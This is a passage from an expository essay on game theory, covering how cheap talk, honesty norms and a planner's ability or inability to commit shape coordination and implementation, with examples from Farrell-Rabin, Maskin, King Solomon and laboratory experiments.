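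Each additional round helps less than the one before. If each expects v when a round fails, the same calculation makes the round worth (2 − v²)/(3 − 2v). Two rounds are worth 0.996, and with further rounds the value approaches 1 but stays below it. A second chance makes holding out less risky, so with two rounds to go, each names their own favourite 94% of the time. A meeting is worth 1.5 to each on average, so a value near 1 means that Pat and Chris still miss each other on about one evening in three, even with a very large number of rounds.

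Farrell concluded that talk cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a little conflict. Suppose the favourite evening is worth 1.1 instead of 2. The value of talk still approaches 1, while the coin gives 1.05, so the two would still spend about one evening in twenty apart. Matthew Rabin later showed that this loss is limited in any game. With enough rounds of talk, each player gets at least 1 here in every plausible equilibrium, which is what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, since at worst a player can give up and say "You choose," as Farrell and Rabin put it.

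The problem disappears if only one of them speaks. Pat says "I'm going to the opera", Chris goes there too, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. Chris does better by staying silent than by joining in a single round of announcements, where the expected payoff is only 0.93. In laboratory experiments, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, also found one-way talk more effective than either one or three rounds of two-way talk.

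### Statements that need no enforcement

Pat can announce the opera and still go to the fight. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether Chris should believe the announcement. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Pat's announcement passes both. If Chris believes it and goes to the opera, Pat wants to be there too. If Pat were planning to go to the fight, sending Chris to the opera would leave Pat alone, so Pat would not want Chris to believe it.

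In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. The statement "I will work hard" fails both tests, since the speaker would rather shirk whatever the partner does and wants the partner to work hard in any case. Talk therefore cannot get them to 7 each, which would need a binding rule.

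Robert Aumann drew attention in 1990 to a case in which only one of the tests fails. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, separately choose what to hunt, and the payoffs are Artemis's, then Calliope's:

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis's statement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But Artemis also wants Calliope to believe it when she plans to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least ⅞ sure that Artemis will too, and the statement gives her no reason to become surer, since Artemis would make it whatever her plans. Aumann concluded that talk is useless here, although both hunters would prefer the stag equilibrium.

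Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, tested a game of this general kind, in which one strategy is less risky than the other. Two-way talk always led to the better equilibrium, while one-way talk did not. The reverse is true in the battle of the sexes, because letting both players talk hinders coordination when they disagree about where to go but helps when they agree and each needs reassurance that the other will take the risk. Aumann's argument implies that neither kind of talk should have any effect, so it seems to underestimate how much talk helps, at least when both players can speak.

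### A coin that two people can make themselves

The fair coin is also self-enforcing. If heads means the opera and Chris will follow the coin, Pat gets 0 by going anywhere else. Someone has to propose the coin, but nobody has to police it. (A trusted party that gives each player a private recommendation can achieve more than a public coin in some games.)

Farrell and Rabin describe how Pat and Chris can produce a fair coin flip by talking, without a designer. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same time. They go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. As long as one of them picks a word at random, each outcome has an even chance, whatever the other says. Afterward, each wants to go where the other is going, so both follow the result. Each has an expected payoff of 1.5, the same as with a designer's coin.

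This lottery does better than unlimited rounds of Farrell's announcements because it gives words a meaning they don't have in English. In Farrell's model, "opera" can only mean that the speaker is going to the opera. The lottery also relies on both players calling the two evenings by the same names. Crawford notes that labels such as "fight" and "ballet" hide how alike the players' positions are. If Pat and Chris could describe the evenings only as "my favourite" and "yours", they couldn't state the rule that matching words mean the opera, but they could still play rock-paper-scissors until somebody won.

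A fair equilibrium exists, but the protocol doesn't select it. The same messages are also compatible with equilibria in which the players ignore them and get 0.67 each, always go to the opera, or use a lottery that favours Chris two to one. Farrell and Rabin doubt that the fair equilibria would emerge in practice and expect each player to argue for their own favourite instead.

Something outside the game, such as a convention, has to settle which equilibrium people play. If couples always go to the opera, Chris gets 1 every time, which is less than Pat gets but more than the 0.93 from a round of competing announcements. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid convention may do better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation. When interests coincide, they think talk does better, because a convention is seldom made for the situation at hand. In one of their examples, two colleagues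 who fail to talk might both head for the diner at the railway station, an obvious place to meet, and get 1 each. With a single sentence in the car park, they would have gone to a better restaurant and got 3 each.

A norm of fairness is another candidate. The game theorist Ken Binmore regards fairness norms as ways to select among equilibria. In his view, people can follow them without outside enforcement because the outcome is already an equilibrium. Fairness could then lead Pat and Chris to the odd-or-even lottery, but it could not by itself hold the two partners in the prisoner's dilemma to high effort. A designer who values fairness can write it into the outcome function, but two people talking must already share the norm and expect each other to follow it. They may also disagree about what it requires. Chris might think it fair to alternate, while Pat thinks whoever bought the tickets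 should choose.

### When tastes are private

So far each player has known which evening the other prefers. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, drop that assumption. Two players choose L or R. A player's type u, drawn at random between 0 and 1, is what that player gets if both choose R. If both choose L, the player gets 1 − u, and if they choose differently, both get 0. A player of type 0.9 strongly prefers R, one of type 0.55 slightly prefers R, and one of type 0.2 prefers L. One of their examples is two pedestrians who meet face to face, each knowing only their own destination, and who can usually coordinate with a glance or a slight lean.

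Under a simple binding rule, each player reports a favourite. If the reports agree, that option is chosen, and if they differ, a coin toss decides between them. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy because naming one's favourite raises its chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points, whatever the other player reports.

Talk has many equilibria here, including babbling and others in which the players often miss each other. Heller and Kuzmics narrow them down by asking which would survive further conversation. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the messages, no new chance to talk would let the players switch to another equilibrium that is better for both. They prove that an equilibrium passes this test exactly when it has three properties:

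- The players never miss each other.
- If both prefer the same option, they choose it.
- The messages convey which option each player prefers, and nothing about how strongly.

A communication-proof equilibrium can't leave the players at risk of going to different places, because if it did, they would both gain by talking again and settling on one place. The result does not depend on how types are distributed or on what the players believe about that distribution.

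The three properties don't determine where to meet when tastes differ. The players may always choose L, always choose R, or hold a lottery in which each adds "odd" or "even" to their message. With the lottery, every pair of types has the same chances of meeting at L and at R as under the binding rule. No one has to enforce the outcome, because after any messages each player wants to go where the other is going. But "always L" is also communication-proof, so the test rules out waste without ensuring fairness. Fairness depends on the players' convention, whereas the designer of a binding rule chooses the tie-break.

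Such talk serves the talkers' own goal. Heller and Kuzmics mention that firms in the 1997 US radio spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. They coordinated successfully, which reduced the competition that an auction is supposed to create.

### Finding out how much someone minds

A coin toss treats a player who hates the fight the same as one who barely minds it. It would be better to let the person who minds more have their way, but the players would have to reveal how much they mind. A game that economists have also tested in the laboratory shows how much is lost because of this need to reveal preferences. Pat and Chris again know each other's favourites, and each gets 1 for meeting at their own favourite place and v for meeting at the other's. The value of v is 0.65 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, and each player knows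 only their own. Giving way loses a player 0.35 if their v is 0.65, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9.

Consider any rule under which they always meet and no money changes hands. A player's report then affects only π, the probability of meeting at that player's favourite place. The player's expected payoff is

π · 1 + (1 − π) · v = v + π(1 − v),

which rises with π whether v is 0.65 or 0.9. Everyone therefore sends whichever report gives the highest π, and both types end up with the same chance of getting their way. Since one player's gain in π is the other's loss, the average payoff must be what a coin gives, (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875, where 0.75 is the average of v. The argument never uses the fact that a rule is binding, so it applies equally to talk. This is also why the messages in a communication-proof equilibrium reveal only which option a player prefers.

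If both players were honest and the one with the lower v always got their choice of place, the average payoff would be 0.905. A binding rule can achieve this average by using payments. Suppose anyone who reports 0.65 pays the other player 0.1. A player with v = 0.9 would gain only 0.05 on average from falsely reporting 0.65, so the payment deters the lie. A player with v = 0.65 gains 0.175 from reporting the truth, before the payment, and so is willing to pay. Both types do better than they would by flipping a coin.

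Without money, the rule has to give up some of the payoff to keep players honest. Suppose that when both report 0.65, the rule tosses a coin but cancels the evening with probability w. A player with v = 0.9 expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92 from reporting honestly and 0.6 × 0.95(1 − w) + 0.4 = 0.97 − 0.57w from lying. Honesty is an equilibrium if w is at least 0.088, so the rule must cancel about one such evening in eleven. The average payoff is then 0.879, barely better than always tossing a coin. Compared with the coin, players with v = 0.65 gain, from 0.825 to 0.852, and those with v = 0.9 lose, from 0.95 to 0.92. Heller and Kuzmics prove something similar for their own game, where no designer could improve on a communication-proof equilibrium for all types.

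Talk can also reveal how much people mind going to the other's preferred place, if the players sometimes miss each other. Each player truthfully announces a v of 0.65 or 0.9. If the announcements differ, the player with 0.9 gives way. If they are the same, the players go back to randomising and miss each other about half the time. This is an equilibrium, but only narrowly, because a player with v = 0.9 expects 0.729 from honesty and 0.727 from lying. The risk of missing each other discourages lying, as the cancelled evening did, but nobody has to be bound to it.

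| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No talk | 0.456 |
| Both announce how much they mind | 0.674 |
| Coin, or talk that always ends in a meeting | 0.875 |
| Binding rule that sometimes cancels | 0.879 |
| Binding rule with payments | 0.905 |

The knowledge is worth at most 0.03 to each player, but they give up 0.2 to get it in the talk equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics also have an example in which revealing intensity through missed meetings leaves players better off on average, so the balance depends on how far tastes differ. The equilibrium is fragile in either case, because two players who have just made the same announcement would both rather keep talking and agree on a place. If they expect to do so, claiming to mind a lot carries no risk, and everyone will claim it.

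The same difficulty arises if a third person makes the decision. In *Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information*, Li, Yang and Zhang let the strength of preference vary continuously, and each player keeps the benefit of their favourite action even when the two fail to coordinate. If the players talk and then choose their own actions, they can report the strength of their preferences on an arbitrarily fine scale, because two players who make the same claim risk failing to coordinate, and stronger claims carry a greater risk. If a third person who wants the highest total payoff hears the reports and chooses both actions, each player can convey at most two messages, and can convey nothing when failing to coordinate is very harmful. The third person would never choose a wasteful outcome after hearing the reports, so nothing deters exaggeration. Li and colleagues attribute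 the breakdown to this missing punishment, not to central control itself.

### Honest announcements in the laboratory

All these calculations assume that people lie whenever they gain from it. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) had 144 students at the University of York play the game with values of 0.65 and 0.9. Each student played only one of three versions: both players announced a value, one randomly chosen player did, or neither did. Students played 20 rounds for £1 a point, with a partner drawn at random from a group of eight each round. Players could announce only 0.65 or 0.9.

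When only one person speaks, a selfish speaker with 0.9 would claim 0.65 and get 1 instead of 0.9, so in theory the listener should ignore the announcement. But if speakers are honest, one announcement is enough to reach the full 0.905. A speaker who says 0.65 gets their favourite, because no listener can have a stronger claim, and a speaker who says 0.9 gives way, because no listener can have a weaker one.

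In the one-speaker version, 81% of announcements were true. Players with 0.9 could have gained by lying, but 79% of their announcements in this version were true. When both players spoke, 78% of announcements were true. Honest speakers with 0.9 then went to the other player's favourite place 87% of the time. Pairs met in 69% of rounds with one speaker, 63% with two and 52% with none.

Two-way talk did worse than its average when both players had 0.65 and said so. They met only 52% of the time, because their announcements gave them no reason to choose one place over the other. With one speaker, the announcement always points to one place. Still, having one speaker instead of two helped only modestly. The difference in meetings was only marginally significant, and only in the last five rounds. The difference in earnings was clearer in the second half of the experiment. Pairs with one speaker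 also fell well short of the 100% meeting rate that complete honesty and obedience would have produced.

Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying. In this game, a dislike worth more than 0.1 would keep a speaker with 0.9 honest, much as the payment of 0.1 did, but no rule would be needed to impose it. Repetition may also have made honesty easier, since a player who gave way in one round could expect to get their way in others.

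### Two agents and a manager

Messages limited to two numbers are a poor substitute for conversation. In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) compared restricted messages with free-form chat and varied who made the decision. Two agents each had to use one of five options, which could stand for software packages. One agent always preferred option 5 and the other option 1, but both lost heavily if they used different options. In each round, a randomly drawn option was best for the group. The agents knew which one it was, but the manager, whose pay was the sum of theirs, did not. When option 1 was best and both agents used it, the agent who preferred it got 54 and the other got 26. If both used option 3, each got 32. Option 3 was the safe choice in every round and always paid both agents equally.

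The experiment had 567 students at the University of Valencia, in groups of three that stayed together for 18 rounds. The agents chose for themselves under delegation, while the manager chose for both of them under managerial control. The table gives results for the last nine rounds. The gain is 0% for a group that always uses option 3 and 100% for one that always uses the best option, and it is negative when the agents often fail to coordinate.

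| Who chooses | Communication | Same option chosen | Gain over option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | None | 69.5% | −108.3% |
| Agents | Set messages between agents | 77.8% | −57.5% |
| Agents | Set messages of advice from the manager | 69.5% | −77.4% |
| Manager | Set messages from the agents | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Agents | Chat between agents | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Agents | Chat that includes the manager | 90.9% | 2.8% |
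| Manager | Chat with the agents | 100% | 44.3% |

Only the combination of a manager and chat did significantly better than option 3. Chat between the agents solved the coordination problem, but they often agreed on option 3 even when both knew another option would give the higher total. Always choosing the best option would have left the two agents about even over the rounds, since each would have benefited equally often, but many pairs preferred to be equal in every round. When agents who chatted without the manager discussed fairness, they were about 27 percentage points less likely to choose the best option, and when they discussed efficiency, they were about 25 points more likely to. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that norms select among equilibria, and they suggest that a fairness norm can select one with a lower total.

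The manager's success depended on honesty that self-interest doesn't explain. The agents had opposed interests, so in theory the manager should learn nothing from them and always choose option 3. With set messages, agents reported the best option truthfully 58% of the time, but only 25% of the time when the truth was worst for them. In chat, at least one agent told the manager the truth in 68% of rounds, and an agent lied in only 3%. Of the 47 agents who ever reported in chat, 36 never lied. They were about as likely to tell the truth when it hurt them as when it helped.

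To find out why, Brandts and Cooper ran another version with preset messages, in which agents could contradict each other, managers could ask for the truth and nobody had to report. Lying fell by less than half as much as it did with chat, and the groups earned no more than before. Something about writing in one's own words seems to matter, but they don't establish what it is.

Managers also made poor use of the reports. With set messages, two matching reports were true 98% of the time, but managers did not follow them in 18% of these cases. A manager who followed matching reports and otherwise chose option 3 would have achieved a gain of 24% over the whole experiment, while the actual managers' gain was −1.6%. The 24% figure assumes that agents would have sent the same reports. If agents had known the rule, the one who stood to lose from the truth could have forced option 3 by contradicting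 the other, so the rule also relies on some agents being honest against their interest.

The experiment assumes that the manager cannot commit to a rule. With commitment, the manager could use the fact that both agents know the best option. For example, the manager could commit to following matching reports and, if the reports differ, giving the first agent option 1 and the second option 5. Differing reports would then leave each agent with their least preferred option, and the two would fail to coordinate. An agent who contradicts a true report would get −30 at best, compared with at least 26 for confirming it, so honest reporting is an equilibrium in which the manager never has to carry out the threat. Always reporting option 3 is also an equilibrium, so the rule implements the goal only partially. Without commitment, the threat is not credible, because after conflicting reports the manager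 would lose 76 points by carrying it out but earn at least 64 by choosing option 3 for both agents.

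## A planner who reads the reports and then decides

King Solomon's threat in the Bible is no more credible than the manager's. Two women each claim to be the mother of a child, and the king announces that he will cut the child in half if both persist. But he wants the mother to have her child, so he has no reason to carry out the threat.

Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, writes out the women's preferences. Ann and Beth each want the child most of all. The mother would rather see the other woman have the child than see it divided, and the impostor would rather see it divided. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as follows:

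| | Ann's ranking | Beth's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is the mother** | Ann, Beth, divide | Beth, divide, Ann |
| **Beth is the mother** | Ann, divide, Beth | Beth, Ann, divide |

Both women know who the mother is, but the king doesn't. Suppose Ann is the mother, and the king's rule is to give the child to a woman who claims it alone and to divide it if both claim it. Beth claims the child whatever Ann says, because she would rather have it divided than let Ann have it. Ann can then only give way or see the child divided, so she gives way. If the king kept to his rule, Beth would get the child. In the Bible the mother does give way, and the king gets the right result by breaking his rule. Artemov points out that this worked only because the women didn't foresee that he would. If both had, each would have named the other as the mother.

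Now suppose both women know that the king will never divide the child. Either Ann or Beth will get the child, and each prefers to be the one who does, whoever the mother is. They face the same contest in both cases, so Ann gets the child equally often whether or not she is the mother. If each woman is equally likely to be the mother, the king does no better than by tossing a coin.

### A price for the child

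In 1989 Jacob Glazer and Albert Ma proposed a solution with payments. *Splitting the Baby in Two* (Ponti, 2000) sets it out for the case of two possible valuations. The mother values the child more than the impostor does, say at 10 rather than 4. The king knows both values but not which woman has which. He sets a price between the two values, say 7, and a fine of 1.

1. One woman speaks first. If she says "hers", the other gets the child for nothing.
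2. If she says "mine", the other woman replies. If the reply is "hers", the first woman gets the child for nothing. If it is "mine", the second woman gets the child and pays 7, and the first pays the fine.

A mother who speaks second will claim the child, since 10 − 7 = 3 is better than nothing. The impostor, speaking first, foresees this and says "hers" to avoid the fine. An impostor who speaks second won't claim the child, since 4 − 7 = −3, so a mother who speaks first can safely say "mine". The mother gets the child either way and nobody pays, but this depends on each woman trusting the other to be rational. Ponti notes other equilibria in which the mother speaks first and gives up the child because she expects the impostor to claim it at a loss.

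The mechanism also requires some commitment from the king. Suppose both women say "mine". Only the mother would pay 7, so the king concludes that the second speaker is the mother and is happy to give her the child. But he wants to settle the dispute without charging the mother, so he would also like to waive the price. If the women expected him to waive it, an impostor who spoke second would claim the child too, and the king could not tell from the claim whether she was the mother. As with Rayco and Sally, the payment is the part of the rule that needs enforcing. The women would more readily believe that the king would collect it if he wanted the money.

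Artemov raises a different objection, that nothing in the story implies the mother would pay more for the child, since the impostor may want the child just as much.

### Maskin's condition and his mechanism

Solomon's difficulty goes deeper than an unbelievable threat. In a paper that circulated from 1977, Maskin asked which goals a fully committed planner can achieve in every equilibrium when the agents know the state of the world and the planner doesn't. Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, survey the answer, which turns on a condition called monotonicity. Suppose outcome a is right in state θ. If the state changes to θ′, and a has not fallen behind any other outcome in anyone's ranking, then a must still be right in θ′. Let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent i likes no better than a in state θ. Where each state has one right outcome, the condition is:

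if f(θ) = a and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then f(θ′) = a.

To see why a planner needs this, suppose some messages form an equilibrium in state θ and lead to a. An agent who changes only their own message can reach only outcomes in Lᵢ(a, θ). In θ′ the agent still likes those outcomes no better than a, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and lead to a. If a is wrong in θ′, the mechanism has a bad equilibrium in that state.

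Solomon's goal fails the test. If the mother is Beth instead of Ann, "Ann gets the child" is still first in Ann's ranking and rises from last to second in Beth's. The outcome has not fallen in either woman's ranking, yet it is no longer the right one. So no mechanism in which the women speak simultaneously can guarantee the king his goal, even if he is completely bound to follow it. Glazer and Ma avoid the problem by adding money and having the women speak in turn.

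Artemov adds a short delay instead, assuming that a mother who must lose her child wants the other woman to have it sooner, while an impostor wants her to have it later. If both women falsely name Beth, Ann can halve the delay by changing one of her statements, which only the true mother would want to do. The delay can be as short as the king likes. But the mechanism also prescribes death for everyone if the women's first statements disagree, which is even harder to believe than Solomon's threat. (Artemov notes that further assumptions about preferences would make this outcome unnecessary.)

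When a goal is monotonic, a committed planner can use the outcomes whose ranking changes. Suppose a planner wants to build a clinic in whichever of two villages, West and East, has an outbreak of illness. The two mayors know where the outbreak is, but she doesn't. She could also build the clinic midway between the villages or send a mobile clinic. The mayors rank the options as follows, from best to worst:

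| Outbreak in | West's mayor | East's mayor |
|---|---|---|
| **West** | West, midway, mobile, East | East, midway, West, mobile |
| **East** | West, midway, East, mobile | East, midway, mobile, West |

The mayor of the sick village prefers visits from a mobile clinic to a building in the other village. The mayor of the healthy village would rather let the sick village have the building than have a mobile clinic spread the illness.

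The planner asks both mayors where the outbreak is. If they agree, she builds the clinic there, and if they disagree, she sends the mobile clinic. Suppose the outbreak is in West. If East's mayor says "West", West's mayor gets the clinic by being honest and the mobile clinic by lying. If East's mayor says "East", West's mayor gets the mobile clinic by being honest and a clinic built in East by lying. Honesty is better for West's mayor in both cases. East's mayor must then choose between a clinic built in West and the mobile clinic, prefers the one in West, and so is honest too. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed if the outbreak is in East, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The threat of the mobile clinic makes the mayor with the weaker claim give way, whereas Solomon's threat made the real mother give way.

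Maskin's canonical mechanism extends this idea to every monotonic goal that has "no veto power", provided there are at least three agents. No veto power means that an outcome counts as right if all agents but one rank it first. Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a number.

- If everyone announces the same state and an outcome that is right in it, the planner carries out that outcome.
- If exactly one agent disagrees, that agent may replace the agreed outcome with another, but only with one they would like no better if the others were telling the truth about the state.
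- In all other cases the numbers pick out one agent, who gets whatever outcome they asked for.

If everyone announces a false state that leads to a wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that some agent prefers another outcome that they would not prefer if the announced state were true. That agent can ask for the other outcome and get it. In the clinic example, if everyone said "East" when the outbreak was in West, West's mayor could ask for the mobile clinic. The request is persuasive because the mayor would not make it if the outbreak were in East. The contest of numbers keeps agents from settling into other disagreements, because an agent who is not getting their favourite outcome can usually change their number and win.

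All this depends on what happens after messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström explain why a planner might not follow her own rules after such a message. She learns something about the state from an objection, and the outcome the objector asks for may not be best for her in any state consistent with that objection. She would then rather "tear up" the mechanism. The contest of numbers is worse, since it may leave everyone but the winner with nothing.

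The agents may also undo a bad outcome themselves. In an example by Maskin and John Moore, agent 1 always ranks three outcomes a, c, b, from best to worst. Agent 2 ranks them c, a, b in state 1 and b, a, c in state 2. The goal is a in state 1 and b in state 2. Letting agent 2 choose between a and b achieves this if the choice is final. But both agents prefer c to b in state 1, so if they can agree on c afterwards, agent 2 will pick b in order to get c. A threat may therefore work only if the agents, as well as the planner, are bound to carry it out.

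### The planner as a player

Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, remove the outcome function altogether. The agents all know the state and send messages simultaneously. The planner then updates her beliefs and chooses the outcome a that maximises

Σ p(θ | m) U(a, θ),

where p(θ | m) is the probability she gives to state θ after messages m, U is her own payoff, and the sum runs over all states. The right outcome f(θ) is now simply the one that maximises U(a, θ). This makes the mechanism a cheap-talk game with several informed speakers.

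Suppose the clinic planner gets 10 from a clinic in the sick village, 7 from one midway, 6 from a mobile clinic and 0 from a clinic in the healthy village, and considers each village equally likely to have the outbreak. Midway always gives her more than the mobile clinic, so without commitment she can't use the mobile clinic to punish disagreement. West's mayor also can no longer prove anything by asking for the mobile clinic. If the planner took that request as proof of an outbreak in West, she would build there. The mayor wants that wherever the outbreak is, and so would make the same request in both states.

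Honesty can still be an equilibrium if a third person knows the facts, such as a district nurse who doesn't care where the clinic goes. If the planner believes the majority and the other two are honest, one person's lie changes nothing, so nobody gains by lying. Baliga and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists for any goal when there are at least three informed agents. With only two, the planner can't tell from a disagreement who lied.

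But there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which all three always say "East", so the planner learns nothing and builds midway. Baliga and colleagues prove that if all such equilibria count, the planner can be sure of reaching her goal only when a single outcome is right in every state, in which case she doesn't need the reports.

They therefore discard equilibria that an agent could upset with a credible objection, adapting a test of Farrell's. An objection is a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium, by which an agent claims that the state lies in some set T, a smaller set than the other agents' messages leave open. The objection is credible if it meets two conditions:

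- In every state in T, the agent strictly prefers what the planner would do if she believed the claim.
- In every other state that the other agents' messages leave open, the agent likes the equilibrium outcome at least as well.

The test resembles Farrell and Rabin's idea of a self-signaling message, because the speaker wants the planner to believe the claim only when it is true.

### One goal that needs commitment and one that commitment defeats

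Baliga and colleagues apply the test to exchange economies with two active consumers and a third who is indifferent. The clinic problem has the same structure as their first example. In the babbling equilibrium, the planner builds midway. West's mayor could object that the outbreak is in West, but the claim isn't credible because the mayor would prefer a clinic in West to one midway wherever the outbreak was. East's mayor can't credibly claim an outbreak in East for the same reason. Neither mayor wants to claim an outbreak in the other village, and the nurse gains nothing from any claim. The babbling equilibrium therefore survives the test, and the planner can't count on achieving her goal, although a binding rule would have achieved it.

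The nurse's silence is the least convincing part of this. The test leaves out any preference for honesty, but a nurse with even a slight preference for it would say where the outbreak is, and the planner could rely on her alone.

Two changes give this example the structure of their second one. The planner has no mobile clinic, and West's mayor ranks the options West, East, midway when the outbreak is in East, because a midway clinic would draw the sick towards West. The goal is no longer monotonic. A clinic in West ranks first for West's mayor and last for East's whether the outbreak is in West or East, but it is the right choice only when the outbreak is in West. So no simultaneous mechanism with a committed planner can eliminate every bad equilibrium. If everyone says "West" when the outbreak is in East, East's mayor would like to object, but would want to object just as much if the outbreak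 were in West.

A planner without commitment does better. In the babbling equilibrium she again builds midway. Suppose West's mayor objects that the outbreak is in East. The mayor prefers a clinic in East if the outbreak is there and one midway otherwise, so the claim is credible and the babbling equilibrium fails the test. The planner achieves her goal in every equilibrium that passes.

An uncommitted planner has the advantage of being able to interpret words by how people use them. If the agents always say "West", a committed planner must still build there, but an uncommitted planner knows she learns nothing from the word and builds midway. West's mayor therefore still has a reason to tell her the truth.

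This is consistent with Hancart's point that a designer who can commit is never worse off, because that point concerns the best equilibrium and this comparison concerns all of them. The two standards also differ, because Maskin's planner must eliminate every unwanted Nash equilibrium, while Baliga and colleagues discard equilibria that fail their test. Maskin and Sjöström report that a committed planner can also achieve many non-monotonic goals under a more selective definition of equilibrium. If she also sends a message of her own, she can usually reach the highest total utility in exchange economies with at least three agents. That goal depends on how strongly people feel, and no mechanism achieves it without her taking part.

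The test becomes harder to apply with more than two states. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, there are three equally likely states, α, β and γ, and the planner chooses d in α and β and c in γ. Agent 1 prefers d to b in α, prefers b to d in β, and likes b best in γ. In β, agent 1 would therefore like to announce "it is β" and get b. If the other agents' messages rule out γ in equilibrium, this announcement is credible and upsets the equilibrium. If their messages are uninformative, the announcement isn't credible, because agent 1 would also make it in γ. The two equilibria give the same outcomes, and the first fails only because the other agents reveal more.

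### A keeper who may use only the goal's own outcomes

*Credible implementation* (Chakravorty, Corchón and Wilkie, 2006) deals differently with threats that are not credible. As Baliga and colleagues describe it, a benevolent "keeper" runs the mechanism without drawing inferences from the messages. The keeper must follow the outcome function, but that function may use only outcomes that the goal prescribes in some state.

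In the original clinic example, this keeper could build only in West or in East. The mayors would then be like two women who know that Solomon will not divide the child, and the keeper would do no better than by tossing a coin. Suppose we add a third state, an outbreak in both villages, for which the mobile clinic is the right response. Each mayor then ranks the options in the order home, midway, mobile, other village. The keeper may now use the mobile clinic, and the old rule works in all three states. When both villages have outbreaks, each mayor names their own village, and the keeper sends the mobile clinic because the reports disagree.

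If the keeper found out that a double outbreak was impossible, the threat would disappear and the rule would fail. This illustrates a paradox from an earlier version of the paper (Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie 1993): a designer can have "too much" information about the economy. Having fewer possible states usually makes a planner's task easier, but here it can also remove punishments. The paper's other findings, for exchange economies, are mostly negative. Credible implementation is possible for the rule that allows every efficient allocation except those that give everything to one person. It is impossible for any fair rule, and for any rule that guarantees an efficient outcome in which nobody ends up worse off than they started.

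Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, let the set of acceptable punishments vary with the state. In their strictest version, even after an agent deviates, the outcome must be one that the goal allows in the true state. The clinic rule fails this requirement, because a lie about a single outbreak sends out the mobile clinic when it isn't the right response. The planner has to learn from the agents which punishments she may use on them. In one example, a competition authority would like to open three national markets but can't credibly let an indebted firm go bankrupt when demand is low or medium. It has to keep the existing monopolies even when demand is high, because a mechanism that threatened bankruptcy at high demand could also cause it at low demand. Gavan and Penta find that such requirements add little difficulty in some economic settings but are impossible to meet when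 preferences can vary widely, whatever definition of equilibrium the planner uses.

A planner who can abandon one mechanism can also abandon its replacement. Vartiainen (2013), in *Mechanism design without commitment*, notes that often no mechanism can withstand every possible redesign. He therefore requires a mechanism to withstand only redesigns that would themselves withstand further redesign.

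### How much commitment is enough

Most planners are only partly bound by their rules. Baliga and colleagues suggest studying a planner who keeps to her rule unless she would gain more than some amount ε by breaking it. In the clinic example with two states, sending the mobile clinic after a disagreement gives the planner a payoff of 6, and the most she could get by breaking her word is 10. If breaking it carries a penalty of more than 4, she will keep to the rule whatever she infers from the disagreement. The source of that penalty depends on who makes the promise. A court can enforce a private contract, as Serrano notes in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (2003), but a government's promises may hold only if other people act on them.

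The necessary cost of reneging can be very small. In *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, Barthélemy and Mengus (2024) study a government that announces its response to every possible private-sector action and bears a cost κ if it deviates. Without commitment, there may be several self-fulfilling outcomes. For example, banks that expect a bailout take more risk, which then makes the bailout worthwhile. To rule out an unwanted action, the government needs a response that makes the action unattractive to each individual. For each unwanted action, the paper finds the least costly such response, and it calls the highest of these minimum costs the cost of controllability. If κ exceeds it, the government can ensure a unique equilibrium.

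Suppose each bank chooses a level of risk between 0 and 1, and loses the squared difference between this level and the share of losses that the government covers. The government sees the average risk x, then chooses a share y to cover and loses (y − x)², so its best choice is y = x. Without commitment, every level of risk is self-fulfilling. If banks expect the government to cover a share of 0.6, they take a risk of 0.6 and the government covers 0.6.

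Now suppose the government wants no risk at all and announces that it will cover only 0.9x. At an average risk of 0.6 it would cover 0.54, so each bank would want to take a risk of 0.54. At any average above zero, each bank wants to take less risk than the average, so zero is the only equilibrium. The government's loss from keeping the promise is at most 0.1² = 0.01. If it promises 0.99x, the loss is at most 0.0001. Any κ above zero is therefore enough, and the government doesn't need to threaten to refuse all bailouts. Barthélemy and Mengus find the same for capital taxation, where a government can rule out bad equilibria by promising a tax rate slightly below the one it would later prefer.

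This works because both sides can adjust their choices by small amounts. If the banks could choose only 0 or 1, the government would have to cover less than half to deter a risk of 1, at a cost of more than 0.25. If the government could also choose only 0 or 1, the cost would be 1. Barthélemy and Mengus add that the result for continuous choices may not hold with imperfect information, fixed costs or repeated dealings. Unlike Solomon and the clinic planner, their government sees what the private sector has done and doesn't need anyone to reveal the state. Solomon and the planner also can't use small adjustments, because a child and a clinic are indivisible.

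### A goal held as a preference

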